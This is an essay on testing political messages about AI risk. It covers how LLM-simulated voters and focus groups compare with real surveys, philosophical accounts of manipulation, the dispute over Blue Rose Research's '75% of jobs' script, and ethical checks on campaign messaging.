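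Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, compared the answers of three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada. The models' estimates for particular groups were less accurate than the survey's overall average. For example, suppose 64% of women and 56% of men support a policy, and the overall figure is 60%. Using 60% for both groups is off by four points for each, while a model that estimates 75% for women and 50% for men is off by 11 and 6. The models exaggerated the differences between groups on some topics and understated them on others. They were least accurate about people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and about racial and ethnic minorities.

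Pew tried a more detailed kind of persona, the digital twin, which copies a particular person. The twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults (Smith 2026, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*). They also exaggerated the differences between groups and made some answers look nearly universal (Smith 2026, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*). The Nature paper, however, found GPT-4 slightly more accurate for white and Republican samples. The results may be compatible, because Pew measured what people think and the Nature paper measured how much an experiment changes their answers. Still, a campaign can't assume that a simulation will reliably predict how conservatives react to a message.

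Giving the model more information about each person can help. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* describes a study in which researchers interviewed people for two hours each and used the interviews to create personas. The personas matched people's answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers when asked the same questions again. But a campaign that can interview a thousand people for two hours each could test its message on them directly.

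Companies that sell human surveys have an interest in these comparisons too. One of them, Verasight, says that its best simulation recovered the overall results on a few prominent political questions and failed on almost everything else (*Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*). It later compared simulated polls with real ones in 14 Senate races and found a typical error in the winning margin of 8.3 points for the simulation and 6.4 points for polling averages (*Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*). The gap is small enough that a campaign might accept it for a much lower price. But an election forecast can be checked against a result, and Recht (2026) points out in *Frontiers in Making up People* that forecasting a count of ballots is very different from estimating something as fuzzy as public opinion, which nobody ever counts.

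### When a party may use a simulated focus group

*Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for political parties that a campaign about AI could also use. The rules depend on the purpose of the group, the harm a wrong answer could do, and how closely the personas match data about real voters.

| Purpose | Harm from a wrong answer | Minimum that Novelli and colleagues recommend |
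|---|---|---|
| Learn how people form and defend views in discussion | Any | A human group, with AI only as an assistant |
| Shorten a list of drafts for internal use | Low | Personas with or without voter data |
| Make limited, reversible campaign decisions | Moderate | Personas built from voter data, preferably corrected by a check with people |
| Choose paid advertising or target voters | High | Personas corrected by a check with people, then human groups or experiments before release |

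They rule out simulation for the first purpose because language models tend to be agreeable and to drift away from their personas. In one experiment they cite, simulated debaters from opposing political camps drifted back towards the model's own norms, so the debates didn't resemble real partisan arguments. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Novelli also told Karpas (2026) that models imitate average behaviour well but are poor at imitating outliers, who can change other people's minds.

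Simulated groups also repeat themselves and soon stop producing new ideas. A researcher who stops when nothing new emerges would therefore stop early, believing she had heard every objection. For example, the simulated participants might never object that the inspectors would all come from the industry, and the campaign would take their silence as agreement.

The second row is the weak point in these rules. If the personas wrongly reject the best message, the campaign will test only the remaining drafts on people and never discover the mistake. Including one or two rejected drafts in the human test would reveal some of these errors at modest cost.

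Low prices create another problem, which Novelli and colleagues call "results shopping". A party faction can rerun a simulation until the results favor the message it already wanted. Human focus groups discourage this because twenty of them would cost at least $88,000 at the prices above. Novelli and colleagues also worry that strategists who get answers within hours will stop running human groups and lose the skill of interpreting them.

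### Seventeen simulated audiences for messages about AI

Safe to Say already tests AI governance messages on simulated audiences. Its *Every recommendation has been stress-tested. Here’s how* describes 17 audience models that represent policymakers' staff, journalists and segments of the public. The service uses each model to assess first whether that audience would pay attention to a message, and then to analyse the wording. Safe to Say calls the method a screening tool, not a poll or a focus group.

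It also simulates what happens when people repeat a message. In its example, an advocate tells a legislator's aide that AI companies have spent $175 million on elections and that the law should ban such spending. After three retellings, the figure is gone, and the last listener hears only that some people want to stop tech companies from donating to campaigns. This is a clever test because legislators often hear about proposals second-hand.

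Safe to Say's description of its method includes no comparison with people. A campaign could check the retelling test by having people pass the message along in 50 chains of three. At the prices in Social Change Lab's bid, the 150 participants would cost about $620 to $1,240.

The audience models may also reproduce what their designers put into them. Safe to Say bases its recommendations on published research, including the Seismic Foundation's ranking and Social Change Lab's trial, both of which put extinction last. If a persona built on those studies rejects a message about extinction, that rejection is not new evidence that the message fails. Readers could easily count the same ranking twice, once as a survey result and again as the reaction of 17 audiences.

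### Recent events and what models learn about AI

A language model has no information about events after its training cutoff unless someone provides it or lets the model search for news. A persona from an older model therefore could not react to the Hugging Face incident as Engagious' participants did. Describing the incident in every persona's prompt would be unrealistic too, because most of the participants had not heard of it. The campaign would need to survey real people to decide which personas' prompts should include it.

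AI risk could also be an unusually bad subject for simulation. Language models are trained on years of argument about whether AI will destroy humanity, much of it by people who think about the question far more than the average voter. A persona of a retired bus driver might therefore treat a warning about runaway AI as familiar and reasonable when a real one would find it absurd. Developers also train their models in how to talk about AI's dangers and the companies that build it, which could make personas calmer than the people they represent, or keener on safety rules.

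None of these studies isolated such a bias, so we don't know its size or direction. A researcher could test for it by showing people, and personas built on several developers' models, the same messages about AI and about another technology, such as GM food. If the personas were much less accurate about AI, or if each developer's model made different errors only on AI, the training would be a likely cause. The human results would have to be new, since published experiments may be in the models' training data.

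## Where clear framing ends and manipulation begins

A campaign can test messages on a human or simulated audience to learn which one works, but the test can't show whether using it would be fair. Omission alone doesn't make a message unfair, because every message leaves things out. The invented message about "systems they cannot control" leaves out the diseases that AI might help cure, just as an industry advertisement about cures leaves out layoffs. Even in a 300-page book, a campaigner would have to choose what to put first.

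It helps to ask what people come to believe after hearing a message, and how the campaign got them to believe it, when separating clear framing from manipulation. Scholars who study manipulation disagree about which part of that process makes it wrong.

### Three accounts of manipulation

Suppose a campaign for compulsory safety tests makes a thirty-second video in which a father describes how his teenage son killed himself after confiding in a chatbot for months. Sad music plays, and the father ends with "This could be happening in your home tonight." His story is true, but he doesn't mention how rare such deaths are.

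*Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2016) defines an influence as manipulative if it doesn't "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's ability to reflect and deliberate. The video is a borderline case by that standard. It gives viewers a real event and a proposal to think about, but the music and the last line hurry them towards a decision. It is hard to say how much reflection is sufficient. *Defining Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2025) also distinguishes manipulation from deception, so a video can be manipulative without containing a lie.

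Sunstein objects to manipulation because it fails to respect people's autonomy and may lead them to choose what is good for the manipulator rather than for themselves. Baron (2016), in *A Welfarist Approach to Manipulation*, wants to redefine manipulation to suit a utilitarian view, in which what matters is how well people's lives go. A utilitarian might accept the video if it led to a law that saved children. But nearly all campaigners think their law is a good one, and this reasoning only justifies the video if they are right.

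In 1996, the philosopher Robert Noggle defined manipulation by the influencer's intentions. In his account, a person manipulates others by trying to make them fall short of certain standards, as the manipulator understands them, such as that beliefs should fit the evidence and fear should be in proportion to the danger. A campaigner who knows that these deaths are rare but hopes viewers will think they are common is therefore manipulating them, while one who wrongly believes they are common is making an honest mistake.

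Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who study the ethics of technology, define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. The sad music isn't hidden, and most adults know what it is for. But the campaign could buy data on which parents search late at night for advice about depressed teenagers, and show the video only to them. Those parents wouldn't know that the campaign had picked them because they were worried.

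The three accounts give different verdicts on different versions of the video:

| What the campaign does | Sunstein | Noggle | Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the deaths are rare and hopes viewers will think them common | Probably manipulative | Manipulative | Manipulative if viewers don't notice |
| Sincerely but wrongly believes the deaths are common | Possibly manipulative | Not manipulative | Probably not manipulative |
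| Announces that it chose this story because it frightened people most in tests | Possibly manipulative | Manipulative if it still wants viewers to overestimate the danger | Not manipulative |
| Shows accurate figures but secretly targets anxious parents | Possibly manipulative | Not manipulative if their fear stays in proportion | Manipulative |

Trippenbach and colleagues come close to the first row. They say that Adam Raine's death may seem more typical than it is because of the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example. They then recommend vivid stories of present harms "regardless of how common they may be". In their defence, they want to make the public care about AI policy, and a parent can reasonably care about a rare danger. They also think other biases make people underrate catastrophic risks, but one bias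 doesn't make up for another, because a viewer who comes to overestimate chatbot suicides is no better informed about extinction.

### The script about 75% of jobs

In March 2026 ITIF attacked Blue Rose Research over its "American Stability Plan" script, which said AI "is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years. ITIF said the figure had "no credible empirical basis" and accused the firm of "optimizing disinformation".

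ITIF is right about the figure. The nearest public claim came from the investor Vinod Khosla, who said that month that 80% of jobs would be "AI-capable" by 2030 (Munis 2026, *Billionaire OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla thinks 80% of jobs could vanish*). Employers won't necessarily eliminate a job because AI could do it, although the article's headline blurs this distinction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that AI could affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies. It cites research in the United States and Denmark that found no link between an occupation's exposure to AI and overall employment, but also several studies that found fewer jobs for people starting out in the most exposed occupations. Of the three camps of opinion that Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes, even the "alarmed" one expects AI to replace a large portion of white-collar labour over roughly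 a decade, not three-quarters of all jobs.

Economists' forecasts of job losses are much lower still. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, 69 leading economists predicted what would happen if AI progressed so fast that by 2030 it could run a business as well as a competent chief executive. They gave this scenario a 14% chance. In that scenario, they expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.1% in 2030. With the 6% unemployment they also forecast, about 56% of adults would still have a job. Roughly 60% have one today, so losing three-quarters of jobs without replacing them would leave about 15%.

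The economists could be wrong, and they finished answering in February 2026, before much of that year's progress in AI. But the speaker in the script says that AI "is projected" to eliminate the jobs, which is a claim about existing forecasts, and Blue Rose doesn't cite any.

Disinformation usually means a falsehood that someone spreads knowingly, and ITIF gives no evidence that Blue Rose knew. The firm's way of choosing messages could have produced the same result without any intent to deceive. In 2024 the Democratic group Future Forward collected hundreds of advertisements for Kamala Harris, and Blue Rose ran the process for deciding which were effective, according to The American Prospect. Suppose a firm tests 100 scripts without checking their facts first, and ten of them exaggerate. The honest ones raise support by three points on average, with a standard deviation of one point, and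 exaggeration adds another two points. If the firm measured the effects perfectly and kept the ten most effective scripts, about six of them would be exaggerated, even if nobody preferred the false ones.

Blue Rose could have tested the same plan with a defensible opening, such as "Economists disagree about how many jobs AI will eliminate, but millions of people are worried about theirs." Comparing the two versions would have shown whether the firm needed the 75% figure, which it couldn't support, and how much of the effect depended on it.

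ITIF has its own interests. ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA among donors of more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. ITIF also uses polls to make political points. For example, its *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), published a month before the dispute, covered Anthropic's argument with the Pentagon over how the government could use the company's models. In that poll, 53% of respondents thought companies should have the right to restrict uses such as domestic surveillance. Anthropic's donation is a reason to look closely at that poll, but it doesn't strengthen the evidence for the 75% figure.

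Blue Rose doesn't seem to have replied in public. Its founder, David Shor, discussed AI and jobs that spring on Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast. The description of the episode, *David Shor and Byrne Hobart on the Politics of a White-Collar Wipeout*, opens with the caveat that nobody knows when or if AI will displace white-collar workers on a large scale. Voters who saw the video would not have heard that caveat.

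### Were the survey questions fair?

ITIF also complained that Blue Rose had offered respondents false choices. In one question, 58% wanted the government to prioritize helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limits tech companies' profits, while 20% preferred incentives for American companies to outcompete the world, even if those companies profit while eliminating American jobs. The other 22% were not sure.

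The first option's drawback falls on companies, while the second's falls on workers. Anyone who wanted both retraining and faster innovation could only answer "not sure". Blue Rose could have randomly varied the drawbacks, telling some people that helping workers would mean higher taxes and others that innovation would mean more retraining. If the 58% had stayed about the same, that result would have been good evidence of what voters want.

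Still, ITIF goes too far when it claims that the answers reveal nothing. Candidates do present voters with lopsided choices, and a party has reason to find out which side would win. Reporting such a result as the public's settled view is misleading. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* did this, and made the question more lopsided by leaving out the downside of helping workers while keeping the downside of innovation. It named the polling firm but didn't mention that the firm works for Democrats.

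Some of ITIF's other complaints are weaker. It accuses Blue Rose of priming respondents with talk of an economy "already rigged for the elite", but those words come from the report's summary, which respondents did not see. The 64% who agreed that things in America are rigged did so in a separate survey in December 2025, three months before the question about workers and tech companies. One of the two main answers in that survey did contain the words "rigged for the elite", so the wording may have contributed to that result. ITIF also says that Blue Rose buried an even split between optimists and pessimists about AI, 44% to 41%, and led with the 69% who thought an AI smarter than humans would be mostly harmful. Both figures are on the same slide, under a heading stating that Americans "aren't wholly anti-AI".

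ITIF could have made more of the other figures in the report. In a second question about optimism on that slide, only 18% were optimistic and 39% were pessimistic. That question was about AI's long-term impact on society instead of its future development, and the answers listed add up to 86%, so at least one is missing. The summary also states that 57% of Americans feel the world is moving too fast for them to keep up. The only matching figure in the tables is the 57% who said that AI is advancing too fast, which people can think without having trouble keeping up themselves.

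### Opening with children while fearing extinction

A message can be accurate and still leave out the campaigner's main reason for sending it. Some campaigners whose greatest fear is extinction open with jobs or children because those subjects test better. Trippenbach and colleagues openly recommend this to other campaigners, but a parent who sees only the resulting advertisement won't know about the recommendation.

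The usual defence is that the harms are real and that the same rules would help with both these harms and extinction risk. A campaigner who would want safety tests for chatbots even if extinction were impossible isn't pretending to care about children. The tech founder who called this overlap in rules the least proven part of his case also expects people to learn more over time. In *Money wins quiet fights but votes win louder ones*, he imagines a parent who worries about AI companions, begins to understand why nobody can make them reliably safe for children, and then sees what that means for other AI systems.

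The founder's main precedent is the case of Molly Russell, a British girl whose father spoke publicly after her death about the harmful posts Instagram had recommended to her. The coroner found that online content had contributed to her death. Britain later passed the Online Safety Act, which covers far more than content of that kind, and ministers have kept adding to it. The founder takes this as evidence that a narrow harm can lead to broad rules.

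It probably is, but Russell's father wanted to protect children and said so, and Parliament widened the law in public. His campaign is therefore not a precedent for keeping quiet about the main reason. More than half a million people signed a petition to repeal the act, and some may have felt it went well beyond what they had been promised.

The objection to opening this way is that it takes a decision away from the audience. Suppose a mother gives up her evenings to campaign for age limits and safety tests on chatbots. A year later the organisers ask her to support an international halt to more powerful AI, which they had wanted all along. She might have joined even if she had known, but they never gave her that choice. The founder writes that decisions binding everyone need everyone "in the room", and also that campaigners don't need "epistemically aligned allies" (allies who share their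 beliefs) to have useful ones. The two ideas are compatible if the allies know what the campaigners want.

Noggle's account distinguishes some of these cases. An advocate worried about both jobs and extinction is choosing which to mention first. One who privately expects few job losses but runs advertisements about mass unemployment is trying to spread a fear he thinks is exaggerated. For Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, the advocate's hidden aim would matter more than his sincerity about jobs.

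The strategy also has practical risks for the advocates. Qureshi summarises an interview about the coalition of unions, social conservatives and environmentalists that opposes AI companies, and reports that people in AI safety are split over whether this movement could distract from the biggest risks.

Companies also give different audiences different reasons. The head of the bank Standard Chartered told shareholders about replacing "lower-value human capital" when he announced that 7,800 jobs would go by 2030, then complained that people had taken his words out of context. Semafor's *We need a new AI vocabulary* points out that executives describe AI differently to investors, who want profits, than to employees, who are a cost. The political groups on both sides that ran advertisements about the cost of living in 2026 also left out their main reason, which was their interest in AI.

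A message like Engagious', which begins with present harms and ends with catastrophe, avoids most of this problem if people hear all of it.

### Saying the main reason first

Some advocates would rather state their main fear at once. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which calls for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI, has put policy and public communication ahead of technical research since 2024. Its president, Nate Soares, argued in a 2025 essay that people worried about AI should say what they believe. In his experience, listeners treat extinction as an embarrassing subject if the advocate seems embarrassed to mention it, and are more likely to take it seriously if she presents it as a sensible concern.

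This is one campaigner's experience, and the message tests offer little support for it. No published test has compared confident and apologetic deliveries of the same warning about extinction. A campaign could run that test cheaply by recording one script both ways.

The blog post *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* also favors telling the general public about extinction directly. It separates persuasion, which changes what people believe, from framing, which changes how much weight they give to beliefs they already hold. It argues that persuasion works best on people who know little about a subject, and works best the first time, so a clumsy first attempt can spoil later ones. According to the post, many people assume that programmers write every line of an AI model and understand how it works. Correcting that assumption gives people a fact they can check,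 which helps them judge the argument for themselves.

One reader proposed attacking AI in general and presenting the wish to "play God" as the real problem, a message that might win more votes. The post's writer hopes that technology will one day make people immortal, so he would be attacking a wish he shares and could not use the message sincerely, even if it came first in every test. Another reader doubted that it would be popular anyway.

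But a sincere message can still be inaccurate. Someone who saw only the title of Soares' book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, wouldn't know that many AI researchers put the risk far lower. An advocate can say plainly what she believes and add that other experts disagree. Her message would lose some force, but people who later heard about the disagreement would have less reason to feel misled.

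### Luntz's memo and the pollsters' rules

In a 2002 memo on how to discuss the environment, Frank Luntz advised Republicans to say "climate change" because he thought it sounded less frightening than "global warming". He reported that one focus-group participant said the term made him think of a trip from Pittsburgh to Fort Lauderdale. Luntz also wrote that the scientific debate was closing against the party but had not yet closed. He advised Republicans to keep stressing the lack of certainty, because he expected voters to change their views if they came to think the science was settled.

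Luntz's advice to say "climate change" instead of "global warming" is easier to defend than his advice to stress uncertainty, since scientists used both terms and neither is false. Some uncertainty did remain, but he could see where the evidence was heading and advised his clients to keep the public from noticing. In 2019 he told a group of Democratic senators that he had been wrong about the climate and asked them to stop using the memo, because it was no longer accurate.

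Campaigners on either side of the AI debate could make the same mistake. A company could use honest disagreement among experts about extinction to suggest that they also disagree about harms that are much better documented. A safety group could quote only the most worried researchers and let people assume the others agree. The public learned about Luntz's reasoning because someone leaked the memo. Campaigners might ask how their own testing notes would look to the people they are trying to persuade.

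Luntz had already been in trouble over disclosure. He had told reporters that at least 60% of Americans supported each item in the Contract with America, the Republicans' 1994 election platform, but wouldn't release the wording of his questions. In 1997 the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) announced that he had violated its code of ethics. The association could do little more than publish its verdict, and he remained one of the best-known pollsters in the country.

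AAPOR expects anyone who publishes a poll to disclose who paid for it, who conducted it, the exact questions, the sampling method, the dates, the sample size and any weighting. Blue Rose's report is incomplete by these standards. It gives dates, sample sizes and the wording of many questions, and states that respondents came from online panels, but it doesn't name a sponsor or describe the weighting. ITIF's release on its own poll names who commissioned and conducted it and gives the number of respondents.

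Publishing a leading question in full lets critics find the problem, as ITIF did, but the question is still leading. Disclosure rules have less effect on message testing than on ordinary polls because they cover published results, and campaigns keep most of their tests private. They also can't protect people who read about a poll in the news, because news outlets may shorten the wording, as Gizmodo did with Blue Rose's even though it had the full text.

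### Checks before a message goes out

Before testing a message, somebody who didn't write it should trace every figure to its source. This would have caught the 75% and might catch subtler errors on the other side. The founder reports a Seismic Foundation finding that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for the foundation, cite its research as evidence that concern has held steady at around 60%. The figures may come from different questions, but a campaigner who repeats either figure should find out which question it came from.

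Researchers can also measure whether a true message leaves a false impression. After showing the video about the father and son, they could ask viewers how many such deaths they think there are in a year. Suppose the typical guess is 5,000 and the campaign knows of 20. The campaign could add the real number to the video and test it again. If the video still raises support for safety tests, the campaign has lost nothing by being accurate. If the effect disappears, most of it came from the exaggerated guess. Researchers can check industry messages the same way, for example by asking viewers how soon they expect AI to cure cancer.

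To find out whether an undisclosed aim matters, the campaign could randomly assign 2,000 people to see one of two versions of its appeal about children. One version would add the sentence "We also want these rules because we think advanced AI could cause human extinction." If support is 70% without the sentence and 68% with it, the difference is within the four-point margin of error, and the campaign has little reason to withhold its main concern. If support falls to 50%, many of its supporters would object if they knew, and leaving the sentence out would be hard to justify.

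Campaigns test a message against opposition to see how well it will hold up, and this can also show whether the message relies on people not knowing the other side. A guest interviewed by The New Republic describes "combat testing", in which voters first see a real advertisement by Donald Trump and then the message meant to answer it. That is realistic, but a real advertisement may itself be unfair, and a good argument can lose to a slick one. To test whether the message is ethical, the campaign should ask a knowledgeable opponent to write the reply, and check the opponent's facts too. For instance, people who had heard the 75% claim could read the economists' forecasts. If they then stopped supporting the plan, the script had worked only because they hadn't seen the forecasts.

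Participants in these tests also deserve care. AAPOR tells researchers not to harm people or mislead them unnecessarily, and a message test may try to frighten people with unchecked claims. Recruiters can warn candidates, without revealing the exact subject, that a session includes upsetting material about suicide or death. Anyone who chooses to leave should still get the full payment. The researcher should count how many people leave each group, since leaving can be a sign of distress.

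After the session, participants should learn which claims were false, invented or unsupported. A correction doesn't always undo a false belief, which is another reason to check the figures beforehand. Participants who were shown a story about suicide should also get a helpline number. In a focus group about extinction, the moderator can keep the last ten minutes for questions and explain that experts disagree about the risk. The moderator shouldn't hand out the campaign's petition, because some people may be frightened enough to sign something they would otherwise refuse.
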